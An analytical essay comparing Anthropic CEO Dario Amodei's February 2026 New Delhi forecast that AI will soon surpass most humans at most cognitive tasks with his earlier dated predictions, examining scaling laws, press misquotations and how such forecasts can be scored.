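# Dario Amodei's February 2026 New Delhi forecast compared with his earlier predictions about powerful AI

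## What Amodei said in New Delhi

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Since 2023 he has repeatedly said in public how soon he expects AI to overtake people at mental work. In a short address to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he said that "only a small number of years" remained before AI models surpassed most humans at most cognitive tasks. It is only partly clear from his wording what level of ability he had in mind, what dates he meant and how sure he was, all of which are needed to compare this forecast with his others.

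The summit was the fourth in a series of international AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The first meeting dealt mainly with existential risks from the most advanced systems, according to Jett and Perlo's *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). By New Delhi, the agenda had widened to jobs, languages and economic development, and more than 250,000 people had registered. Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the event at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. On the main day, even Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI had only five to 12 minutes each, according to The News' *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints* (2026).

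Amodei spoke 769 words in 314 seconds, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He spent most of them on India, covering the Bengaluru office that Anthropic (2026) had announced three days earlier, a partnership with the technology company Infosys, and tests of Claude in regional languages. The passage on timing is fewer than a hundred words long.

### The wording

Google published the speech that Pichai (2026) gave at the same ceremony as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*. Anthropic seems not to have published Amodei's, so his exact words have to be taken from machine transcripts of the recordings. One transcript is Digital Watch's, and the other two are of videos of the address, CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) and ET Digital's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The transcripts get some proper names wrong. One has "CLODS"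 for "Claude's", and another has "Promethe" for the charity Pratham. In the passage on timing, though, all three have the same words, apart from a stutter and a stray full stop in Digital Watch's version.

That is decent but not conclusive evidence, because two of the three transcripts came from the same website. NDTV's printed quotation is a further check. It has "to surpass" where the transcripts have "surpassing", which doesn't change the meaning.

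### The passage, clause by clause

Amodei introduced the passage as "my fundamental view" and began by saying that AI had been "on an exponential for the last 10 years". A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If ability is now at level A and doubles every d years, it will reach a higher level L in d × log₂(L/A) years. With a doubling time of one year, a target eight times today's level is three years away, and one 64 times today's level is six years away. Amodei didn't give the current level, the target level or the doubling time, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. The ten-year trend is his reason for expecting the threshold soon, but listeners could not have calculated the "small number of years" from it.

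He then described the trend as part of "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Engineers kept the pattern going for decades, at roughly two years per doubling, though no law of physics required it. Amodei's analogy has no unit comparable to components per chip and no doubling period, and "a sort of" suggests that he meant it loosely. It conveys that he expects regular progress to continue.

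Amodei's statement in the speech that "We are now well advanced on that curve" is slightly odd, because an exponential has no beginning, middle or end, since every stretch is a magnified copy of the one before. The phrase makes sense only in relation to a destination. About an hour later, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who moderated a conversation with Amodei on the summit stage, recalled him speaking of being "towards the end of the exponential", a stronger image than the one in the speech (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026).

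Amodei then forecast that there were "only a small number of years" left for AI models "surpassing the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things". The grammar is loose, but he plainly meant the years remaining until models reach that point. "Only" implies a short wait, but the phrase could mean two years or five.

Read literally, Amodei's two uses of "most" set a modest standard. Most humans have no training in most skilled work, such as programming, reading chest X-rays or drafting contracts, so a model could beat most humans at programming and still be worse than every professional programmer. It could even beat most humans at the work of nearly every occupation while each worker remained better than the model at their own job. One could argue that the models of February 2026 had already met this standard for a fair share of written work. Amodei probably meant something more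 demanding, given what he said next, but his wording leaves this unclear. It is also unclear how to count "things". AI would pass "most" of them at different points depending on whether one counted distinct tasks, working hours or wages.

He then said that "we're increasingly close to" what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, his term for millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. That is a far higher standard than outdoing most humans. But he immediately explained the term using a lower standard, as a set of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that outdo "most humans at most things" and "coordinate at superhuman speed". This definition adds to the earlier clause that there would be many agents, working together faster than people can.

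The two levels also differ in timing. Amodei put the lower level a small number of years away but gave no timeframe for the country of geniuses. He called it "increasingly close," which would be true whenever AI was making progress. A listener could reasonably take the two sentences as one forecast, with the second restating the first, though a stricter reader would say that he gave a timeframe only for the lower level.

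### How the press altered it

Many people learned of the forecast through news reports, few of which kept Amodei's wording. The most common change was to the time. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, wrote that the world was "only a few years away" in a report carried by Rediff as *Anthropic CEO Highlights India's Key Role in AI Governance* (2026). Business Today's video headline, *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In 'Few Years'* (2026), put "Few Years" in quotation marks, although Amodei did not use the phrase. Replacing "a small number" with "a few" is a small change on its own, since the two are near synonyms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *PM Calls for Human-Centric AI at India Summit* (2026) changes the meaning more with "within a few years", because "within" turns an approximate time into a deadline.

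Dropping "most" distorted the forecast more. The trade publication exchange4media (2026) reported that AI "could surpass human cognitive abilities within years", and the Business Today headline also described AI as surpassing "Human Intelligence". Neither specified which humans or which tasks, so a forecast that AI would beat the typical person at most tasks became one that it would beat people in general. Anyone who compared those reports with Amodei's earlier statements would think he had predicted a higher level of ability in New Delhi than he had.

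Reporters also changed how certain he sounded, in both directions. In the speech, he did not use "could" or "may" when discussing timing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and exchange4media each added "could". An article in Business Today (2026) said such systems "may be only years" away, while the same outlet's headline used "Will".

Two news reports put the words "for most things" in the wrong sentence. Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026) opens its direct quotation with "For most things, we're increasingly close", so the phrase qualifies how close we are to a country of geniuses. In the transcript, the phrase ends the previous sentence and limits the range of tasks. Rediff's copy, which credits the Press Trust of India, has the same error, so it very likely began at the agency and spread with its text.

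The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps an online monitor of AI incidents, and software wrote its entry on the speech. According to that entry, *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026), Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm without proper regulation. The speech contains no such figure, which would in any case be a probability of disaster rather than a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

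### Threshold, window and confidence

A complete forecast of this kind has a threshold, a window and a confidence. The threshold is the level of ability the forecaster says AI will reach. The window is the range of dates in which the forecaster expects AI to reach it. The confidence is the probability the forecaster attaches, or the hedging words if no probability is given. Together they make a claim of the form "the probability that AI reaches level L by date t is p". For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 one AI model will outscore the median adult on at least 60 of these 100 tasks." Anyone with the list of tasks could check in January 2029 whether this had happened, though a single outcome would be little evidence of whether 70% was the right figure.

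A forecaster can bring the date forward by choosing an easier threshold, without having become more optimistic about AI. A forecaster who keeps the date and threshold but changes "will" to "could" has weakened the forecast, even though a headline would look the same. "Three years" means 2026 when said in 2023 and 2029 when said in 2026, so comparing two such statements requires adding the years to the date of each speech.

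In New Delhi, Amodei forecast AI that surpasses most humans at most cognitive tasks. The forecast period starts on 19 February 2026, and he gave no end date. If "a small number" of years means one to five, AI would reach this threshold between early 2027 and early 2031, but that range is an interpretation, not one Amodei committed himself to. He also gave no probability. He spoke flatly, and only the phrase "my fundamental view" signaled that he was offering an opinion. That sounds like high confidence, but a five-minute ceremonial speech leaves little room for careful hedging, so it would be rash to translate his tone into a percentage.

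Amodei also did not say which tasks count, which people the models must beat, or who would do the measuring. Without those details, two people looking at the same AI system in 2029 could both cite the speech and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

Shortage of time explains some of this, but naming a year takes only a second or two, and Altman did so on the same day. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) quotes him as saying that "by the end of 2028" more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them. *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration." Altman's forecast is still hard to test, because "intellectual capacity", like "intelligence", has no unit of measurement, but he gave a deadline and acknowledged doubt.

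### Capability and diffusion

In his conversation with Matthan and Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of Infosys, that same morning, Amodei distinguished what AI models can do from their diffusion, or spread through the economy. Matthan suggested that Amodei had recently "walked back" his vision by saying that society would take a long time to change even once the country of geniuses arrived. Amodei answered that there was a "duality" between the technology's capabilities and the time they take to spread. He argued that even if progress stopped that day, the economic impact of existing models could still grow well beyond its present size, because companies adopt new tools slowly. He expected the delay to be longer in developing countries.

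In the same answer, Amodei said "We're not there yet". He had just mentioned software engineering and biomedical innovation, so "there" may mean the country of geniuses that Matthan had asked about, or only the biomedical work.

Nilekani's examples show that diffusion has its own pace, separate from that of model improvement. His colleagues needed nine months to get an AI system for farmers working safely at scale in the Indian state of Maharashtra. A version for Ethiopia took three months, and one for animal husbandry, with the dairy cooperative Amul, took three weeks. He attributed the speed-up to what the teams had learned from each earlier project and did not credit better models.

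Economic statistics therefore cannot settle whether the New Delhi forecast was right. AI could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in 2028 while growth and employment barely changed, if firms were slow to use it. A boom could also come from wider use of models that do not meet that threshold. The distinction between capability and economic effect is fair, but it also means a forecaster can always blame a disappointing economy on slow adoption. Direct evidence comes from comparing models with people on the same tasks.

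Amodei spoke more tentatively about economic results than about capability. He told Matthan that he had once imagined AI bringing growth of 10% a year to rich countries, and asked whether growth in India could reach 20 or 25%, though he said the number "sounds absurd".

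## 2017 to 2023: the scaling argument and the first dated forecasts

When Amodei appealed to an exponential in New Delhi, he was repeating an argument he dates to about 2017. The argument is that AI models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and more data, and that little else matters. In the summer of 2023, he began making dated public forecasts based on it.

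### The Big Blob of Compute

In his first AI job, in Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese technology company Baidu, Amodei had to build the best speech recognition system he could. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that he saw "very consistent patterns" in the results as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, though he did not yet have a theory to explain them. At first he thought the patterns were specific to speech recognition, but by 2017 he had also seen them in robotics and in the video game Dota.

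He wrote the idea up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Speaking to Patel again, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he placed the document in 2017 but also said that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had just come out. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so the year is approximate. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little beside a few basic ingredients. He recalled listing seven:

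1. the raw amount of compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective (the goal that training pushes the model towards) that keeps working at any scale
6. normalisation, and
7. conditioning, both of which keep the calculations inside the network numerically stable.

This causal claim implies that AI will improve if developers supply more of the ingredients, but it includes no date or level of ability.

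The scaling hypothesis is also broad enough to cover changes of method. Labs now follow the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Amodei counts this as another objective under the fifth heading, and told Patel that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. Patel, drawing on Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that a system that could learn as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to master a spreadsheet. He suggested that the labs may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed it was a puzzle that models train on trillions of words and people don't, but guessed that it would not matter. He may be right, but a hypothesis that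 fits almost any method that works at scale is hard to refute and gives little help with predicting dates.

Amodei was less sure of the scaling argument in the early years than he later became. In 2026, he said the idea had been "a 50/50 thing" when he first saw the scaling in 2019. He did not say what had a 50% chance of happening, or by when, and a probability recalled seven years later, after things have gone well, is weaker evidence than one written down at the time. Still, it is consistent with what he said in 2023. He recalled thinking in 2020 that GPT-3 had already captured the essence of language, and wondering whether adding reinforcement learning would help more than making models bigger. He was surprised by how much further plain scaling went.

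### The law for loss against compute

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is a paper from Amodei's time at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei, listed last of the ten authors, provided guidance. The team trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

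Their measure was the loss. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss there is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over the whole test text. A perfect predictor would score zero. When the team chose the best model size for each compute budget and supplied enough data, the loss L followed a power law in compute C:

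L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Multiplying the compute C by ten multiplies the loss L by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. One petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 2.66 and ten give 2.37, so the typical (geometric average) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7% to about 9%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

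The regularity impressed people because it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, while details such as the network's depth and width hardly mattered. Nobody has a settled explanation for it. In 2023 Amodei guessed that language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and many increasingly rare ones, so each tenfold increase in compute lets a model learn the next most common set.

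The loss cannot keep falling forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that it must level off above zero, and estimated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Later treatments therefore often add a floor to the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, writes the law as L∞ + AC^−α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that scaling can reach, and treats it as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings. By August 2023 Amodei was telling Patel that the scaling laws were "starting to bend", although he thought the last small gains in prediction might be the most valuable.

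Converting compute into calendar time requires knowing how fast compute grows. Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023, in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. Under the 2020 formula, that growth lowers the loss by about 8% to 14% a year.

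Amodei told the senators that the product of the three quantities was a rough measure of a system's "power or intelligence", though all three are inputs to training. A twentyfold yearly rise in the input and a 14% yearly fall in the error describe the same trend, and a speaker's choice between them strongly affects whether progress sounds explosive or gradual.

### Why a falling loss does not give a date

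Neither unit measures human ability. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model can lower it by getting slightly better at common phrases, while the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works barely affect it. In 2023, Amodei said this would be his best guess at the cause if scaling ever stalled, though he did not expect it to.

Specific abilities can also appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that steady improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Amodei compared the loss to the climate and a specific ability to the weather on one day. He could forecast GPT-3's loss very precisely, but not when the model would learn arithmetic. In such cases, he told Patel, the probability of the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand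 before the model gets a sum right. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong would miss this gradual improvement and then show a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a related difficulty with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 35%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options share the rest evenly, but wrongly if one of them gets 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how scale changes the probability of each wrong option as well as the correct one, and the loss on ordinary text does not provide that information.

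Figures that the labs released in late 2026 show that a model with lower loss is not always more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the loss after the text-prediction stage), but they scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

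This holds for more than a few models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that, among models whose developers publish their parameters, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs' closed models.

The loss trend can also change pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have mispredicted even the loss.

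Loss is still a useful measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so tracking prediction is key to understanding progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much weight to give the loss, and neither explains how to convert a particular loss, such as 2.1, into a level of ability, such as a lawyer's.

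### The assumption that supplies the date

Amodei judges progress by comparing models to people. In February 2026 he said models had moved from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, about as fast as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two". If each step took a year or two, models cannot be many years from the highest human level. The timing of these steps comes from his impression of successive models, not from a scaling law.

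The scaling argument also holds only if no ability along the way is beyond the models' reach. In 2023 Amodei argued that what models could not do no longer seemed "different in kind" from what they could. A few years earlier a sceptic could have said that models would never reason or write programs, but by 2023 they had begun to do both. He made the same point in late 2024, saying that truly convincing "blockers" were running out (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024). This is a reasonable argument from experience, but it depends on critics having thought of the right obstacles. They could overlook an ability that people have without noticing.

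Amodei himself had given a good reason to distrust this ladder of educational levels. He told Patel in 2023 that he once pictured intelligence as a scale with the village idiot and Einstein close together near the top, so that a machine would pass both almost at once. Instead, he saw that the human range was wide and that models entered it at different times for different tasks. They could write a page without the letter "e" better than most people while making silly mistakes in simple proofs. He concluded that "intelligence isn't a spectrum". If so, a model can perform like a doctoral student in one subject and a schoolchild in another, and the date when AI reaches a given level depends on the tasks chosen.

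### July 2023: the warning about biology

Amodei made the first of his two dated forecasts that summer on 25 July 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee about the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying which steps towards such a weapon require expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Existing models could help with some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wrote that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put appropriate guardrails and mitigations in place.

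The window therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The threshold was narrow. It required a model able to supply every missing piece of know-how, but not that anyone carry out an attack. "Substantial risk" could cover a wide range of probabilities. The following week Amodei told Patel that he would not call it 100% and said, "It could be 50-50".

In his spoken remarks, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) prints in full, Amodei repeated the two to three years and the "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written statements, had already told the room that "a number of you" put the timeline at two years, and that it might be shorter. His summary made a conditional risk with a range of dates sound close to a deadline.

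The condition makes the forecast hard to score. Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place by the time of the hearing, so the warning would not be shown wrong if no catastrophe occurred. Scoring it would require testing what the models of 2025 and 2026 could do with their safeguards removed.

Amodei also wrote in the same testimony that within two to three years, AI systems "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across many fields of science and engineering. This broader prediction got less attention than the biology warning, but it is closer to his later forecasts. The phrase "may facilitate" is very loose, though, since it could also describe what a good search engine does.

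### August 2023: an hour's conversation

Amodei made the second forecast in the interview that Patel published on 8 August 2023. Patel asked when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said that it depended on the threshold. He chose a model that someone could talk to for an hour or so and find "basically like a generally well educated human", and said this "could happen in two or three years", which means between August 2025 and August 2026.

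This threshold was more concrete than the one Amodei used in New Delhi because he specified an activity and a length of time, but it still left some room for interpretation. Patel immediately called it a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a person in conversation. Amodei was probably describing the quality of the conversation rather than the model's ability to pass for a person, since a model that knows Japanese history, electronics and baseball in equal depth might be recognizable by how much it knows.

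He thought the main thing that could keep the forecast from coming true was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. He considered it unlikely that developers would run out of data or compute, or that scaling would fail for some deeper reason, but allowed that "We could hit a wall tomorrow". He also assumed that spending on the largest models would rise about a hundredfold. By the 2020 formula, a hundredfold rise in compute alone would lower the loss by about 21%, but the formula does not relate loss to the ability to converse like an educated person.

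His most important caveat was that a model that met this standard might not threaten humanity's existence, be able to take over most AI research, or seriously change the economy. When Patel asked how a machine could pass such a test without replacing workers, Amodei gave two reasons. One was that average skill is often not worth much. To speed up AI research, he said, a model has to add something to the work of the thousand best experts, and being better than the average person at every task would not be enough. The other was friction in adoption, because even if a chatbot could in principle do everything a customer service department needs, the company would still have to work out how to fit it in.

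He was less careful earlier in the interview, when he listed several thresholds, including AI that could match the economic productivity of the average person, and said he suspected that "they will all come within a few years". A listener could reasonably have expected the economic effects to follow soon after the conversational ability.

When Patel spoke with Amodei again in February 2026, two and a half years after the forecast, he told him, "You were right." But Patel said he felt unsatisfied, because he had expected the kind of system Amodei had forecast to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. He still hired people for tasks that involved only reading and writing text. Models did a passable job of these tasks but did not improve with his feedback as an employee would.

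Patel's verdict is an interviewer's judgement, and neither man cited an experiment with hour-long conversations. Patel also remembered the forecast as firmer than it was, saying "We should expect" where Amodei had said "could". The forecast still deserves credit, because Amodei committed in advance to a window only a year wide, and Patel agreed that the ability had arrived on time even though he was inclined to press Amodei on the shortfall.

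Patel was disappointed because he had relied on an inference that works well for people. Someone who can talk intelligently for an hour on almost any subject can usually learn an office job in a few months, which is why employers interview candidates. The models of early 2026 could hold that kind of conversation but could not reliably learn an office job, so the forecast came true but the consequence Patel had inferred from it did not.

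## October 2024 to April 2025: powerful AI is defined and dated

In 2023 Amodei tailored the threshold to his audience. To the senators he described a model that could supply the missing steps of a biological weapon, and to Patel one that could hold an hour's educated conversation. In October 2024 he set out a general threshold in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay for general readers on his personal website. He called AI that met it "powerful AI" because he disliked the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence). Most of the essay describes what such AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if everything went well. He needed the definition mainly to mark the point from which to count those benefits.

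### The six properties

Amodei pictured powerful AI as much like the language models of 2024, though he said it might combine several models or use a different design. It would have to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. No person could do all of this, since laureates usually excel in only one field. The novels would be harder to judge than the proofs, because critics have no agreed test for a great novel.

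The second property is access to every "interface" that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. The model can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take instructions from them. Amodei then set a much higher standard by adding that it does all these things with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world", so a model that surpassed every living mathematician but was poor at ordering materials online would not qualify.

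Third, the model has to work alone. Someone gives it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the task as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. Small error rates matter much more in long tasks than in short ones. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. With 1,000 steps, it would need to get each one right about 99.93% of the time to succeed on half its attempts. This arithmetic overstates the difficulty, because people and models can both notice and repair their mistakes. But it helps explain how a model can answer an expert's questions well and still be unable to do the expert's job.

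Fourth, the model has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei wrote that in theory it could even design new ones for itself. This property mostly makes the threshold easier to reach, because AI could qualify without being able to fold laundry or lift a patient out of bed.

The fifth property is that the computers used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or slower software. A million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking in a day as ten million people. To achieve this, a company needs enough chips as well as a good enough model.

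Last, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. A test of a single copy would not measure how well the copies divide up a problem, share results and catch one another's errors.

Amodei summarised this definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has since given different figures for the number of geniuses. Early in 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, to imagine 10 million people who were all "polymathic Nobel Prize winners in any field". A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay mainly about the risks of AI, put the number at 50 million. Both figures fit the original definition, which allows for thinking equivalent to that of anywhere from ten million to several hundred million workers. Someone who knew only the slogan could miss the requirement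 that the AI be able to work unsupervised for weeks.

Powerful AI, as defined, requires all six properties, so it arrives only when the last of them does. The probability of having it by a given year therefore cannot exceed the probability of having the least likely property by then. Evidence that models will soon be brilliant at mathematics and biology helps date only part of the definition.

### "As early as 2026"

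In the essay's only sentence on timing, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but he allowed that it might instead take "much longer". He acknowledged that many people doubted it would come soon and some doubted it would come at all. He thought the question deserved a separate essay, which he would probably write at some point, and in this one he simply assumed that powerful AI would come "reasonably soon".

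Saying that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 means only that the probability of it existing by the end of that year is too large to ignore. This differs from a central estimate, which is usually the median, the year in which the probability that powerful AI already exists passes 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and a 15% chance in each of the next three years. The remaining 45% covers every later year and the possibility that it never arrives. The cumulative probability F(t) rises from 10% in 2026 to 25%, 40% and 55% in the following years, so the median is 2029. This forecaster can honestly say that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, while thinking it 90% likely that it won't. Another forecaster who gave 2026 a 60% chance could use the same words. Amodei's mention of "much longer" suggests that his probabilities had a long tail of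 late dates, but it isn't enough to work out his median.

If 2026 passed without powerful AI, a forecast that gave 2026 as the median would have been wrong on the most natural reading, but one that gave it as the earliest plausible date would hardly have been wrong at all.

The definition contains a second date. Amodei noted that the millions of copies it describes matched the size computing clusters would reach "by ~2027". On a strict reading, a model could be intelligent enough in 2026 but not meet the definition until there was enough hardware to run that many copies. He may have expected some clusters to be ready sooner, or he may not have meant the number of copies as a strict condition.

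Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, he would expect the medical results between about 2031 and 2036. ITPro, a technology news site, mistook this interval for the time until powerful AI arrives, reporting that he "argues it'll happen within the next five to 10 years". That would have put its arrival between 2029 and 2034, but the essay gives 2026 and no later year.

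### How Amodei remembered the sentence in 2026

Amodei later remembered the forecast as firmer than it was. Discussing *Machines of Loving Grace* in his February 2026 interview with Patel, he first recalled thinking that "we might get this powerful AI", then said, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027." He called this a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

The recollection replaces the essay's "could" with "we'll" and treats the earliest date as the expected one. It makes 2027 the fallback, though the essay mentions that year only in connection with cluster size. It also reduces the open-ended "much longer" to a year or two.

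Amodei probably made the common, innocent mistake of attaching later dates to his earlier definition. He named 2026 and 2027 together many times in the months after the essay, and Patel had just read him a company forecast that took its description of AI from the essay and gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027. The 2026 interview is therefore poor evidence of what he forecast in October 2024.

Weeks earlier, Amodei had been closer to his 2024 essay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he cited that essay for the view that powerful AI might be only one or two years off, "although it could also be considerably further out". This kept the hedge but moved the earliest date. One to two years from January 2026 is early 2027 to early 2028, whereas the 2024 essay had allowed for arrival during 2026. He also wrote that the timing of powerful AI "deserves an essay of its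 own", which he had first suggested he might write 15 months earlier.

### November 2024: extending the line

Amodei discussed the dates more fully with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. Fridman went through the definition of powerful AI and pressed him for a date. Before answering 2026 or 2027, Amodei said he was "not at all confident" and predicted that people would crop out that caveat and spend the next two years repeating the dates as his definite view.

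Amodei got the dates by extrapolation, a method he called "totally unscientific". He said models had been at the level of a high school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and were now "starting to get to PhD level". Developers were also adding missing abilities, such as controlling a computer and generating images. Eyeballing that rate, he said, "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

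Amodei cited results on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, where the best score had risen in ten months from 3% or 4% to about 50%. He also estimated that most leading companies were then working with models at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected that scale to rise to a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, with attempts at $100 billion clusters by 2027. If that was not enough, developers would need still more scale or a more efficient way of using it.

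The extrapolation relies on school levels, which end at the doctorate. Most people with doctorates never do work of Nobel standard, so the step from a doctorate to that standard could be much bigger than the earlier steps. School levels also measure knowledge and reasoning, but the definition also requires working unsupervised for weeks and cooperation among a million copies.

Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei said his "strong instinct" was that no ceiling would stop models below the human level, because people show that this level is possible. Above it, he thought the ceiling would vary by field. He saw a lot of room for models to surpass people in biology, where whole university departments struggle to combine what their members know about the immune system. In other areas, he said, the ceiling might be "very close to what humans have done". His argument that scaling will bring models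 to the human level is therefore stronger than any argument that it will carry them past the best people in most fields, as his definition requires.

Amodei did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation to 2026 or 2027. He said developers might run out of data or be unable to build large enough clusters, or a disaster in Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. He thought the most likely outcome was "some mild delay" relative to those years, though he didn't know how long. He also still saw "worlds where it doesn't happen in a hundred years", but fewer and fewer of them. His central estimate in November 2024 was therefore a little later than the years usually quoted, perhaps 2028 if "mild" means a year or so.

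The episode opens with a short excerpt from the interview, cropped as Amodei had feared. In it, he extrapolates to 2026 or 2027 and then mentions the worlds with a hundred-year delay. The excerpt leaves out "not at all confident", "totally unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong and his mention of a mild delay, so a listener who stopped after the first minute would have heard a more confident forecast than the one he gave.

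### Objections to the definition and to the pace

Amodei himself objected to dating AGI. He asked Fridman to imagine people in 1995 saying that "someday we're going to have supercomputers", which would then be able to sequence the genome. Computers did get faster and helped sequence the genome, but no clear threshold separated supercomputers from the computers before them. Likewise, he believed in AGI if the term meant that AI would gradually do more of what humans do and then go further, but he considered it a meaningless buzzword if it meant "some discrete or separate thing".

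This is hard to reconcile with giving a year for the arrival of powerful AI. If ability rises smoothly, the arrival date depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses, and a small change in the threshold can move the date by years. Amodei's answer to this problem is the six properties, which are much better than an undefined "AGI" but include no tests or pass marks. In 2026 he told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it". That might be true of the complete country, but if its abilities had arrived one at a time, it would not help anyone choose between 2026 and 2027 as the arrival date.

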